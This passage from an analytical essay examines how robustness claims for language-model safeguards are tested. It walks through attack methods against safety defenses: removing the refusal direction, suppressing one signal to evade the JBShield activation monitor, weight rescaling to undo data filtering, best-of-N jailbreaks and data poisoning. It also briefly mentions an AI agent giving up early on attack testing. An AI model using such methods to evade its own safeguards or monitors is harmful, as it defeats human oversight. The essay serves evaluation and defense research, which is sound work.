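Tuning matters more for the effort an attack requires, because designing one can take an expert weeks. But with published weights, only one person has to do that work. Others can copy a successful prompt, and someone who removes a safeguard by fine-tuning can upload the resulting model. An attacker may also be able to do the most computationally intensive part of the work on a different model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computation they use, reports that gradient-based attacks developed on a substitute model can transfer to the target with a fraction of the computation. It also finds that the computation needed to break a single model varies up to about fivefold with the kind of harm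 requested, so a single figure for the model can be misleading.

The objection is strongest when a critic uses one tuned attack to dismiss the whole technique. The critic can answer it by running the same attack method on another model. Tramèr and colleagues did this with ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them. Their best attack reduced accuracy to 15% on a model that used one reconstruction method. They then trained a model with a different reconstruction method and ran the same attack without further tuning, which reduced accuracy to 13%. Two models are a small sample, but the second result makes it much less likely that the attack exploited a quirk of the first model.

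Even if the attack had failed on the second model, that model could still have had a weakness of its own. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, broke many language models but had to adapt their prompts to some of them. One model, trained to resist a well-known automated attack, was very sensitive to prompts containing worked examples.

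### Choosing the best of many settings

Tuning an attack can also inflate its measured success rate. Suppose testers try 20 settings of an attack on 100 prompts, and each setting has the same independent 5% chance of succeeding on each prompt. If the testers count a prompt as broken when any setting succeeds, they will report a success rate of about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The testers could instead report only the setting that did best over all 100 prompts. This reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it, since the best of the 20 settings would typically succeed on about 9 prompts by chance. To remove it, they can choose the setting using 50 prompts and measure its success on the other 50, where it will average 5% again. If one setting really worked on 60% of prompts, it would almost certainly do best on the first 50 and then succeed on about 60% of the rest.

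In symbols, let b(x, a) be 1 if setting a succeeds on prompt x and 0 if it fails. The success rate of the best single setting is

maxₐ meanₓ b(x, a)

and the rate with the best setting for each prompt is

meanₓ maxₐ b(x, a)

The second expression can never be smaller than the first, and the gap tends to grow as testers add settings.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that two defenses against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, failed against attacks that involve no fine-tuning, with success rates as high as 96%. The more effective attack removes the direction associated with refusal from the model. Its headline success rates use the best of 96 settings for each prompt, but the researchers also measured what happens with a single setting:

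| Defense and prompt collection | One random setting | One setting chosen on other prompts | Best of 96 for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |

On AdvBench, most of the attack's success against SEAM remains after the correction. On HarmBench, the single chosen setting worked poorly, but trying five chosen settings brought the rate to 90%, so the attack still needs only a few tries. The result for TAR is less clear, because the model complied with 5% of the BeaverTails prompts before any attack and one chosen setting barely raised that. Sampling 96 answers per prompt from the unattacked model would help show how much of the 26% comes from repeated tries.

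The best-of-96 rate is valid if readers know what it measures. An attacker who has the weights can try every setting and keep whichever answer is useful. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it, which is appropriate for a worst-case claim. But an attacker who can't tell correct instructions from incorrect ones can't pick the best of 96 answers, so the rate for a setting chosen in advance is more realistic for them.

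Comparisons also have to account for the number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries, following earlier advice to compare repeated-attempt success rates only at equal budgets. The model without the defense should get the same number of attempts too, because picking the best of 96 settings will also raise the measured success rate there.

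The contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed a similar gap between single attempts and pooled ones. In one challenge, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If submissions were independent, 500 would have an 87% chance of including at least one success. The researchers compared people with the automated search in 29 scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in each. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, while the search succeeded in 69%.

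### Claims with a budget

Researchers can state the attack budget a defense was tested against instead of claiming that it resists every attacker. The rating for safes that Qi and colleagues use as a comparison is a good model. AmSec's *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog* explains that the 15 minutes in a TL-15 rating are net working time, and that the listed tools include common hand tools, portable electric tools and carbide drills. Under the testing organization UL's standard (2009), testers attack only the door and front face of a TL-15 safe. Other classes cover attacks on the body, or with torches and explosives.

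The rating assumes an attacker who knows the safe's design. According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, a page from a company that sells safes, testers study the drawings and engineering specifications beforehand and have about 20 minutes to plan. A safety claim can likewise assume that the attacker knows the defense fully but has limited resources. The claim for Ballast, the invented technique, does this with a limit of 500 steps. An attack that needs more steps doesn't refute that claim, although it would still interest anyone facing an attacker with more resources.

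Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is convincing when any attacker could easily run the longer attack, but less so if the computation needed rises from an afternoon on one machine to a month on a thousand, which would put the attack out of reach for most people. The limit should therefore reflect the computing power expected attackers have, and the length of a paper's own experiments is a poor guide to that.

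Released weights also differ from safes because nobody will interrupt an attacker working on a downloaded file, while fifteen minutes may be long enough for a safe's alarm to bring the police. Small budgets are therefore less useful for released weights. They make more sense when a company keeps control of the model, a situation that the weakened attack of Hossain and colleagues resembles.

Claims about how much effort it takes to break a defense can also become outdated. A successful attack sets only an upper limit on that effort, and someone may later find an easier attack. Authors also need to say whether their figure includes the human work of designing the attack. The safe test measures only working time, and counts of training steps or queries also leave out preparation. If adaptive attacks need as much careful design as Tramèr and colleagues found, preparation may be the largest part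 of the effort, although the automated searches of Nasr and colleagues suggest that it is shrinking.

A precise claim is harder to write for a language model than for an image classifier, where researchers can at least agree on how far an attacker may change the pixels. For a language model, the attacker's budget has to specify which kinds of access and how many attempts are allowed, and what counts as a harmful answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of this research, argues that the field's problems have become less clearly defined as well as harder to solve and evaluate.

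### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

The recent case of JBShield shows why adaptive attacks are useful and why a repaired defense is hard to judge. JBShield monitors a language model's internal activations for two signals, one associated with harmful subjects and the other with a known type of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only when both signals are strong. The JBShield paper reported that an adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B had a success rate of 0%.

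In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) point out that the original paper doesn't describe this attack in detail and that its code isn't public. They designed their own attacks, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the model and the detector but can only add text to the end of a request. They limited the search for that text to 600 steps.

An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse had a success rate of 6.1%, because JBShield still flagged nearly every prompt. An attack that only suppressed the signal for harmful subjects reached 50%, and one that did both reached 53.4%. JBShield flags a prompt only if it detects both the harmful-subject signal and the jailbreak signal, so an attacker has to suppress only one. The jailbreak signal stayed strong in every prompt the combined attack produced. A second part of JBShield, which adjusts the model's activations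 to steer it toward safe answers, reduced the success rate to 30.7%.

These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. The 50% and the 53.4% both represent 47 successes out of all 100 requests, so the combined attack did no better overall than the one aimed only at the detector. Either result refutes the claim that adaptive attacks of this kind never succeed.

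Derya and Sunar then recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, from 10 to 50, and ran the attack again on each version. The attack succeeded on 38 to 59 of the 100 requests, so the weakness didn't come from one unlucky calibration. Their explanation also applies to any other version that requires both signals, if an attacker can suppress one and still get a harmful answer. They tested only Llama-3-8B, so it is uncertain how easily attackers could do this on other models.

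Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), compares activations at three layers and five positions in the prompt with the patterns typical of ordinary harmless and openly harmful requests. It flags any prompt that fits neither pattern. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 133.

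Those prompts were designed to fool JBShield, so catching them is only weak evidence that RTV would stop an attacker who knew about it. Derya and Sunar therefore designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The best one succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 steps, about 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. They argue that the attacker's goals conflict, because suppressing refusal moves the activations away from the pattern of a harmless request.

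This is a plausible reason to expect RTV to be harder to break, but the 7% applies to attacks of at most 600 steps, designed by the people who built the defense. The average run used most of those steps, and an attacker with more computing power could continue. Derya and Sunar doubt that more steps would help much, since the successful runs needed only 181 on average and the remaining requests seem inherently harder. But JBShield's inventors had also reported a failed adaptive attack before outsiders found one that worked.

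An attacker could also choose a different kind of prompt. RTV detected only 58% of jailbreaks from PAIR, a method in which a language model writes and revises natural-sounding requests, while JBShield detected 77%. The 42% that RTV missed didn't necessarily succeed, because an undetected prompt may not get a harmful answer. But someone who had read the paper would probably try natural-sounding prompts before optimizing a string for hundreds of steps.

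## How much it means that no attack has succeeded

If a year passes without a reported break of a defense such as RTV, the defense may be strong, or nobody competent may have attacked it. Survival is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the testing could have found a weakness, so readers need to judge how good the testing was.

### Who was looking

Detection power depends on the testers' skill, access, time and incentives. Skill can matter more than time. For example, weeks of repeating ordinary fine-tuning might have revealed less about TAR's second checkpoint than the gentle start that Qi and colleagues designed for it. Access matters because people who can only chat with a model can't change its weights. A reward keeps testers working after the easy ideas have failed, but it also steers them toward the kinds of attack that the rules reward.

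Survival means only that nobody has reported a break, so it also depends on whether testers publish the attacks they find. If the testing has detection power d and the testers publish a working attack with probability r, the effective detection power is d × r. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.5, it is 0.45, and survival multiplies the odds of robustness by 1.8 instead of 10. Someone who wants to misuse the model won't publish, and a company's testers may have signed confidentiality agreements. A researcher may also decide that one more broken 8-billion-parameter model isn't worth writing up.

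Readers can't estimate d when failed attacks go unreported. If ten capable teams each spent a month attacking a checkpoint and gave up, that would be good evidence for the checkpoint. But if none of them reported the attempt, the public record would look the same as if nobody had tried.

Download counts can't replace such reports, because most people who download a model want to use it. Even a count of fine-tuning runs could mislead. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's behavior back to its training data, describes fine-tuning the strictly filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens. About 85% of them came from the collection of biology papers that the model's makers had used to attack it. The purpose was to find out which words in the papers improved the model's answers, but from outside the run would look like a serious attack.

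The time since a checkpoint's release is also a poor measure of how well it has been tested. A checkpoint that nobody attacks for two years has no more evidence behind it than on the day of its release, and people usually lose interest in a model as newer ones appear.

### Three hundred failures

When testers do report their attempts, statistics provides a simple bound. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Excluding every p for which this is below 5% leaves

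p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures and no success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

Without such a bound, readers can mistake zero observed successes for a success rate of zero. *Bootstrapping*, a common way to estimate uncertainty, resamples the observed results, so if every attack failed, every resample contains only failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of Best-of-N attacks, warns that the method then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although the exact 95% upper bound is 3.6%. That figure is for 100 trials, with the 5% error probability split between both ends of the interval. The rule of three puts all 5% at the upper end and gives 3%.

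A rate below 1% can still be much too high. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model has a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 attempts, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to lower the bound to 0.1%, and no number of failed attempts would lower it to zero.

### Attackers who learn

The rule of three assumes independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Best-of-N attacks come close to this because a program alters each request at random, regardless of earlier results. John Hughes and colleagues introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) and found no significant relationship between the successful alterations and the content of the request. Language models that examined successful and failed versions couldn't tell what distinguished them. An attacker who can't see why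 an attempt succeeded learns little that would help with the next one.

The rule of three bounds the success rate only for attempts like those already made, but adaptive attackers study their failures and change their approach. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.02% chance of success per attempt, and the chance doubles after every 100 attempts. She has an 87% chance of failing 300 times in a row, after which the rule would put her success rate below 1%. She then has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once in the next 300 attempts. If she still hasn't succeeded, her chance of success rises to 1.28% per attempt for the following 100, which is above the bound.

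### How success grows with attempts

Repeated attempts can turn a small success rate into a large one. Hughes and colleagues reported that with 10,000 altered versions of each request, their attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024. Later audits showed that errors by the automatic judge may have inflated such figures. The growth also looked regular enough to extrapolate, since −log(ASR) fell roughly as a power of N, where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts per request.

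*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how this pattern can arise. For one request with success probability p, the chance of failing N times is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. The average over many requests falls more slowly if some of them hardly ever succeed, because those requests account for most of the remaining failures. In the data of Hughes and colleagues, Llama 3 8B departed from the pattern because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the decline.

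Extrapolating from a few attempts to many depends on how often attempts succeed on the hardest requests. For example, a single attempt might succeed 1% of the time on average on each of two models. On the first, each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every request. On the second, each attempt has a 10% chance on a tenth of the requests and no chance on the rest. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has broken about 63% of the requests on the first model and 10% on the second. After 1,000, the figures are almost 100% and 10%.

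*Depth, Not Breadth* reports a mixture of this kind. Some forbidden behaviors appeared on nearly every draw, others appeared rarely, and a large share never appeared in 100 draws. The researchers tried to predict the results of larger budgets with a statistical model that allowed some behaviors to be impossible, but its assumptions fit the data poorly. Prediction is difficult partly because 100 draws can't distinguish an impossible behavior from a very rare one. A request with a 0.01% chance of success on each draw will fail all 100 times in 99% of cases. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. It suggests that the switch to faster growth reported at high numbers of attempts may come from the limited size of the datasets.

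Some of the growth may also be an artifact of scoring. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested repeating unchanged requests many times. This appeared to succeed on 100% of the requests when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. The "strongest attack" that a checkpoint survived may therefore have ranked first only because of how the attacks were scored.

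Near misses are more informative than a count of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise predictably as the sample grows, so they can extrapolate from a small test to a deployment with far more queries. They can therefore predict a problem before any query has produced the behavior. But the forecast assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, which is more reasonable for ordinary users than for someone designing prompts to defeat the model.

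For fine-tuning attacks, testers can extend the training instead of repeating the attempt. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three full passes at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it had been at release. The average increase was 0.372 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale that Hossain and colleagues also use.

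At the highest learning rate on Llama-3.1, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. Elsewhere, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks restored harmful behavior only by damaging the model's general abilities. Zloczower and colleagues recommend doubling the length of the attack to see whether it does better, a check taken from research on image classifiers. If it does, the original test ended too early to support a claim that the defense survives longer attacks.

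### Finding a weakness that is known to exist

A positive control measures detection power more directly, by attacking a model known to be vulnerable. Zimmermann and colleagues designed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer with one that gives only two answers. They train this layer to give one answer for a particular image and small variations of it, and the other for at least one variation the attacker is allowed to make, so a successful attack must exist. They then run the attack originally used to test the defense on this modified network, and repeat the procedure for many images. A competent attack should succeed almost every time.

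The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defenses. One attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed 96% of the weaknesses that the researchers had made sure were there. After they corrected how the attack handled some of the network's layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, it scored 1.0. The defense's survival of the original attack was therefore almost no evidence that it was secure, and nobody could have known this from the number of images attacked.

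Passing the test is weaker evidence about an attack than failing it. Zimmermann and colleagues found inadequate attacks that passed, which can happen because a planted weakness can be easier to find than a natural one.

Testers of language models usually use the untreated model as their control. The circuit-breaker tests showed that an attack can succeed on that model and still be too weak to get past the defense. A better control would keep the defense but include a known way around it. The makers of Ballast, the invented technique, could train ten Ballast models like this and give them to testers without revealing the way around. If the testers found it in three of the ten, the estimated detection power for such weaknesses would be 0.3. That estimate would be better than a guess, though with only ten models its 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.65.

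### Two public records

Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT published two image classifiers in 2017 and invited anyone to attack them. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the other classified objects in the CIFAR-10 collection. Attackers could change each pixel by at most 30% of the full brightness range for MNIST and 8 of 256 brightness levels for CIFAR-10. The group kept the weights secret at first, but later released them and maintained a public ranking of the best attacks.

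Years of attempts lowered accuracy under attack only slightly, from about 89% to 88% on MNIST and from about 47% to 44% on CIFAR-10. Nobody recorded the total hours, but the ranking included partial progress, so readers could see that gains were shrinking as methods improved. Similar methods had reduced other defenses to 0% accuracy, which served as a positive control. This is strong evidence for a narrow claim about two models and small pixel changes. The CIFAR-10 model still failed on more than half of the attacked images.

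The AI company Anthropic collected a different kind of record for its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen what users send to its Claude models and what the models write back. Participants had only chat access and tried to obtain answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic reported these results:

| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
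| Duration | Two months | About one week |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four people got past every question, one with a universal jailbreak |

A universal jailbreak is a single approach that works on the whole list. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in the bounty. The system tested in the bounty refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the demonstration used a revised version.

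The outcomes may be consistent with each other. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demonstration. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e^(−3000/3700), or 44%. Bounty participants could easily have found none even if their system had been no stronger than the one that people later broke, so their 3,000 hours without a success are only weak evidence that it was stronger. This comparison is rough, because the hours are estimates and the systems, participants and questions differed.

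### Deep Ignorance

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are among those reported to have withstood fine-tuning the longest. To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on biology relevant to biological threats. They ended up with 6,178 terms, and the stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of them. On a set of labeled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but about 42% of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers then trained the models on 550 billion tokens, enough for the unfiltered model to exceed 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

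They found that many of these questions could be answered without much knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, while guessing would be expected to score 25%. The 8.5-point gap between the models is well beyond the sampling error of about 1.6 points on each score, but it leaves fairly little room to observe a recovery.

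The main attack trained each model on two passes through the same collection of papers, about 10,000 steps in all. The researchers ran it four times, all at the same learning rate. Two runs changed all the weights, and two trained a small set of added parameters. The filtered models resisted better than those with circuit breakers alone. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly removed the circuit breakers' protection, but it left the filtered models unchanged. This comparison is a useful positive control because it shows that the attacks could recover knowledge that a defense had only suppressed.

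O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. They think other forms of tampering would likely work better, and one attack on the models' internal activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. They don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be getting good training data, noting that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to create. Their models also had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Finally, filtering may protect only against precise technical knowledge. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove generally harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

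The leaders of this project later helped write a much more cautious assessment of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that second-party tests support only several hundred steps of resistance, a finding Hossain and colleagues cite. This doesn't contradict the Deep Ignorance result, because that came from the inventors' own tests, but a reader who knew nothing else about filtering should expect second-party tests to find less resistance there too.

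There is reason to expect filtering to do better than that record, because an attacker has to teach the model knowledge it never learned. Most earlier defenses tried to suppress or remove knowledge the model already had, and attackers could bring it back. But the effort required to teach a filtered model may still be small in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The Deep Ignorance attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour.

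### An outside test of the filtered models

An outside test of the weights appeared in October 2026, about 14 months after their release. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Domenic Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise, a rival defense.

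Different weights can produce exactly the same model behavior, and the attack exploits this. If two weights affect the output only through their product, doubling one and halving the other leaves every answer unchanged but alters how strongly each weight responds to further training, and so how quickly the model learns. In a single comparison on a small language model, such a rescaling cut the training needed to restore suppressed knowledge from 280 steps to 25.

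For the main test, Rosati and colleagues trained the models on 1,173 WMDP questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 others. They repeated each condition three times with the questions in a different order:

| Model and preparation | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
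| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The last row is in effect a positive control, because rescaling left the unfiltered model's knowledge intact. Yet after the attack, that model scored slightly below the filtered model as released. A low score after this attack therefore can't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

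The row for the faster filtered model is harder to interpret. Before any attack, O'Brien and colleagues had measured scores of 39.9% for this model and 52.8% for the unfiltered one on the full set of questions, so 293 steps may have closed the original gap. But training on quiz questions can also teach shortcuts, such as preferring long answers. With only 100 held-out questions, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test didn't include an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster, which would have been the fairest comparison. The effect of rescaling is predictable for plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, but other methods need separate analysis.

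Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the reported resistance is "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. Their data support the more careful statement they make later, that the advantage can disappear in these runs and with this budget. The original claim concerned 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers, so training on 1,173 quiz questions does not refute it. But the test does make slow recovery weaker evidence of a lasting barrier.

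Deeb and Roger had defined complete removal as weights that reveal nothing about the forgotten answer. In a more general mathematical argument, Rosati and colleagues show that even this doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Suppose a model multiplies its input X, either +1 or −1, by a single weight a, and the correct answer is X itself. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The training error is ½(a − 1)², so one gradient step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, after which the model is always right.

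Measuring that effort is more informative than recording whether an attack succeeded within a fixed budget. *DETER* (2026) does this for its own models, which are filtered to remove medical knowledge. It counts how many tokens of medical papers an attacker must train a filtered model on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. For each model, the attacker uses whichever learning rate and schedule requires the fewest tokens. Applying the same measure to the Deep Ignorance checkpoints would show how much of their reported resistance remains when the attacker chooses the settings.

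### When AI systems do the attacking

Software already does much of the tuning that once took up researchers' time. The automatic search by Hossain and colleagues ran 7,560 trials across nine attacks. AI systems now help design attacks too. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search that used language models did almost as well as the best human participant. Rosati and colleagues needed only one data-center processor for their attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and they state that generative AI tools helped them design and run their experiments. They don't say how much of the work the tools did, so their study can't show what such systems could achieve alone.

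A weak checkpoint will probably be broken sooner if AI agents can do attack research. Suppose finding its weakness takes 1,000 hours of expert work on average, and experts spend 50 hours a year on it. The checkpoint will last about 20 years on average. If ten AI agents work on it around the clock, each a tenth as productive as an expert, they do the equivalent of 8,760 expert hours a year, and the average survival time falls to about six weeks.

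The additional hours help only if the agents are able to find the weakness, and ten copies of one AI system may all miss the same things. An AI system that declines to work on attacks, or gives up early, could record many failed attempts while having little chance of finding a weakness. Testers can check for both problems by giving the agents models with planted weaknesses.

Automated testing also helps readers because a program can log every attempt, including the failures that people rarely publish, and testers can repeat the procedure whenever a more capable system becomes available. If they don't, a checkpoint's past survival becomes less reassuring. Suppose a checkpoint has a 53% chance of being robust after surviving human testing. A new AI system that can find 90% of the weaknesses people missed would have a 42% chance of breaking it.

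## From 7B research models to frontier deployments

If skilled attackers, human and automated, have failed to break a checkpoint with 7 billion parameters, its makers must still show two things before they can claim that the technique would protect a deployed frontier model. The first is that the technique works on a far larger model. The second is that it adds protection when people use the model through a service, as they usually do, whose operator screens messages, watches accounts and can change the system at any time. Each needs its own evidence, because a technique that works at every size may add little to a well-guarded service, and a service may withstand attacks even though its model's weights are easy to break.

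### What changes as models grow

Larger models memorize more of what they read. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same material and fitted a power law to their memorization scores,

s(N) = CN^α

where N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.269 for word-for-word reproduction and 0.111 for recovering the same knowledge in paraphrase. A model ten times as large would therefore score about 1.9 times as high on reproduction and 1.3 times as high on paraphrase. The law can't continue for long, because the scores can't exceed 1 and reproduction was already close to that at 7 billion parameters.

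When a defense only hides what a model knows, more stored knowledge favors the attacker because there is more to recover. After unlearning, models of all sizes scored similarly on the material they were meant to forget, but this doesn't show that large and small models would be equally hard to retrain. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge from models that also seemed to have forgotten it.

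Larger models also learn faster from few examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that in some settings they were more vulnerable to poisoned data, which is harmful examples that someone has slipped into the training set. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters under malicious fine-tuning, accidental contamination and planted contamination. The larger models learned harmful behavior faster, even from very little harmful data.

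Defenders can use the same ability. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models needed fewer examples of an attack to learn to resist it. When the weights are published, however, the attacker trains the model last and can overwrite what the defender taught it. Fast learning therefore probably favors the attacker on an open model, but may favor the defender when only the defender can change the weights.

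Stronger reasoning makes a successful attack more valuable. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, jailbreaks reduced performance much less in the more capable Claude models than in the less capable ones. Stronger reasoning could also make data filtering less effective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter missed, or from examples supplied by a search tool. They didn't test models large enough to check this.

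They also say that a model lacking the relevant knowledge has to work through a dangerous problem at length in its written reasoning, which gives monitoring software more to detect. This helps the defender only where someone is monitoring, so stronger reasoning favors an attacker who has the weights and can run the model unmonitored.

Models of different sizes and families also go through different post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks was 0.84 without post-training and 0.76 with it, and other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models usually ended up more harmful, especially at 1 billion parameters. After the attacks, they refused about as often as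 the pretrained models but wrote better answers to harmful requests. Post-training therefore doesn't consistently make attacked models more or less harmful, and a result on Llama may not even predict the direction of the effect on another company's model.

### Prompt attacks across sizes and families

Howe and colleagues studied Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tests used models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. In these tests, an attack succeeded if adding a string of characters made the model change a correct answer, so the researchers didn't need a judge to decide whether an answer was harmful.

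Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which had undergone safety training, larger models were better at resisting attacks on their refusals. Howe and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from such training.

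They then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, which brought the attack success rate below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. To test how far the protection extended, the researchers moved the attacking string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones gained resistance more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string was at the beginning.

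These results make it hard to state a simple rule about transfer between model sizes. A tester who broke only a small model by moving the string slightly would have underestimated the defense on a large model, while someone who saw a large model resist both of the later positions would have overestimated the defense.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs to each side. Let D be the computation the defender spends on this training, and A the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. Over the range they studied, the relation was roughly

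A = kDᵝ

with β below 1 for every model size. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation raises the attacker's cost by only 41%. But larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favor, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually become cheaper than attack if this continues. Their evidence concerns mostly classifiers and attacks on the input, so it can't show how well a large model would resist fine-tuning.

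A smaller comparison also found no reliable effect of size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 jailbreak prompts each. The attacks succeeded on 30.8% of prompts against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 62.0% against Mistral-7B, and 20.0% against Phi-4, the largest model. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64 (p = 0.12).

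The correlation suggests that larger models were somewhat more robust, but with seven models it would have to reach about −0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The study therefore can't rule out a fairly strong effect of size. It also can't separate size from other differences, because the models came from five companies. The results are provisional. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated its ratings against human ones. A preliminary check by a person found much less harm than Phi-4 had.

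They also tried four defenses on two of the models. One has the model paraphrase a request before answering it. With this defense, attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the increase on Mistral is two extra successes and could easily be chance.

The improvement on Llama is also doubtful. Niloy and Rahaman scored the defenses with a simpler judge that searches for standard refusal phrases, and it missed phrases written with curly apostrophes. In the main test, that error accounted for at least 49 of the 102 successes recorded against Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the nine successes recorded before the defense may also have been refusals. The comparison is a good reason to test a defense on several model families, but it is weak evidence that this defense works on one family and fails on another.

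A defense can also transfer well. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that adding its technique to existing methods reduced relearning on both model architectures it tested, without lowering general knowledge scores. The technique's inventors ran these tests themselves, and they compared different model families but not models of very different sizes.

### Filtered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

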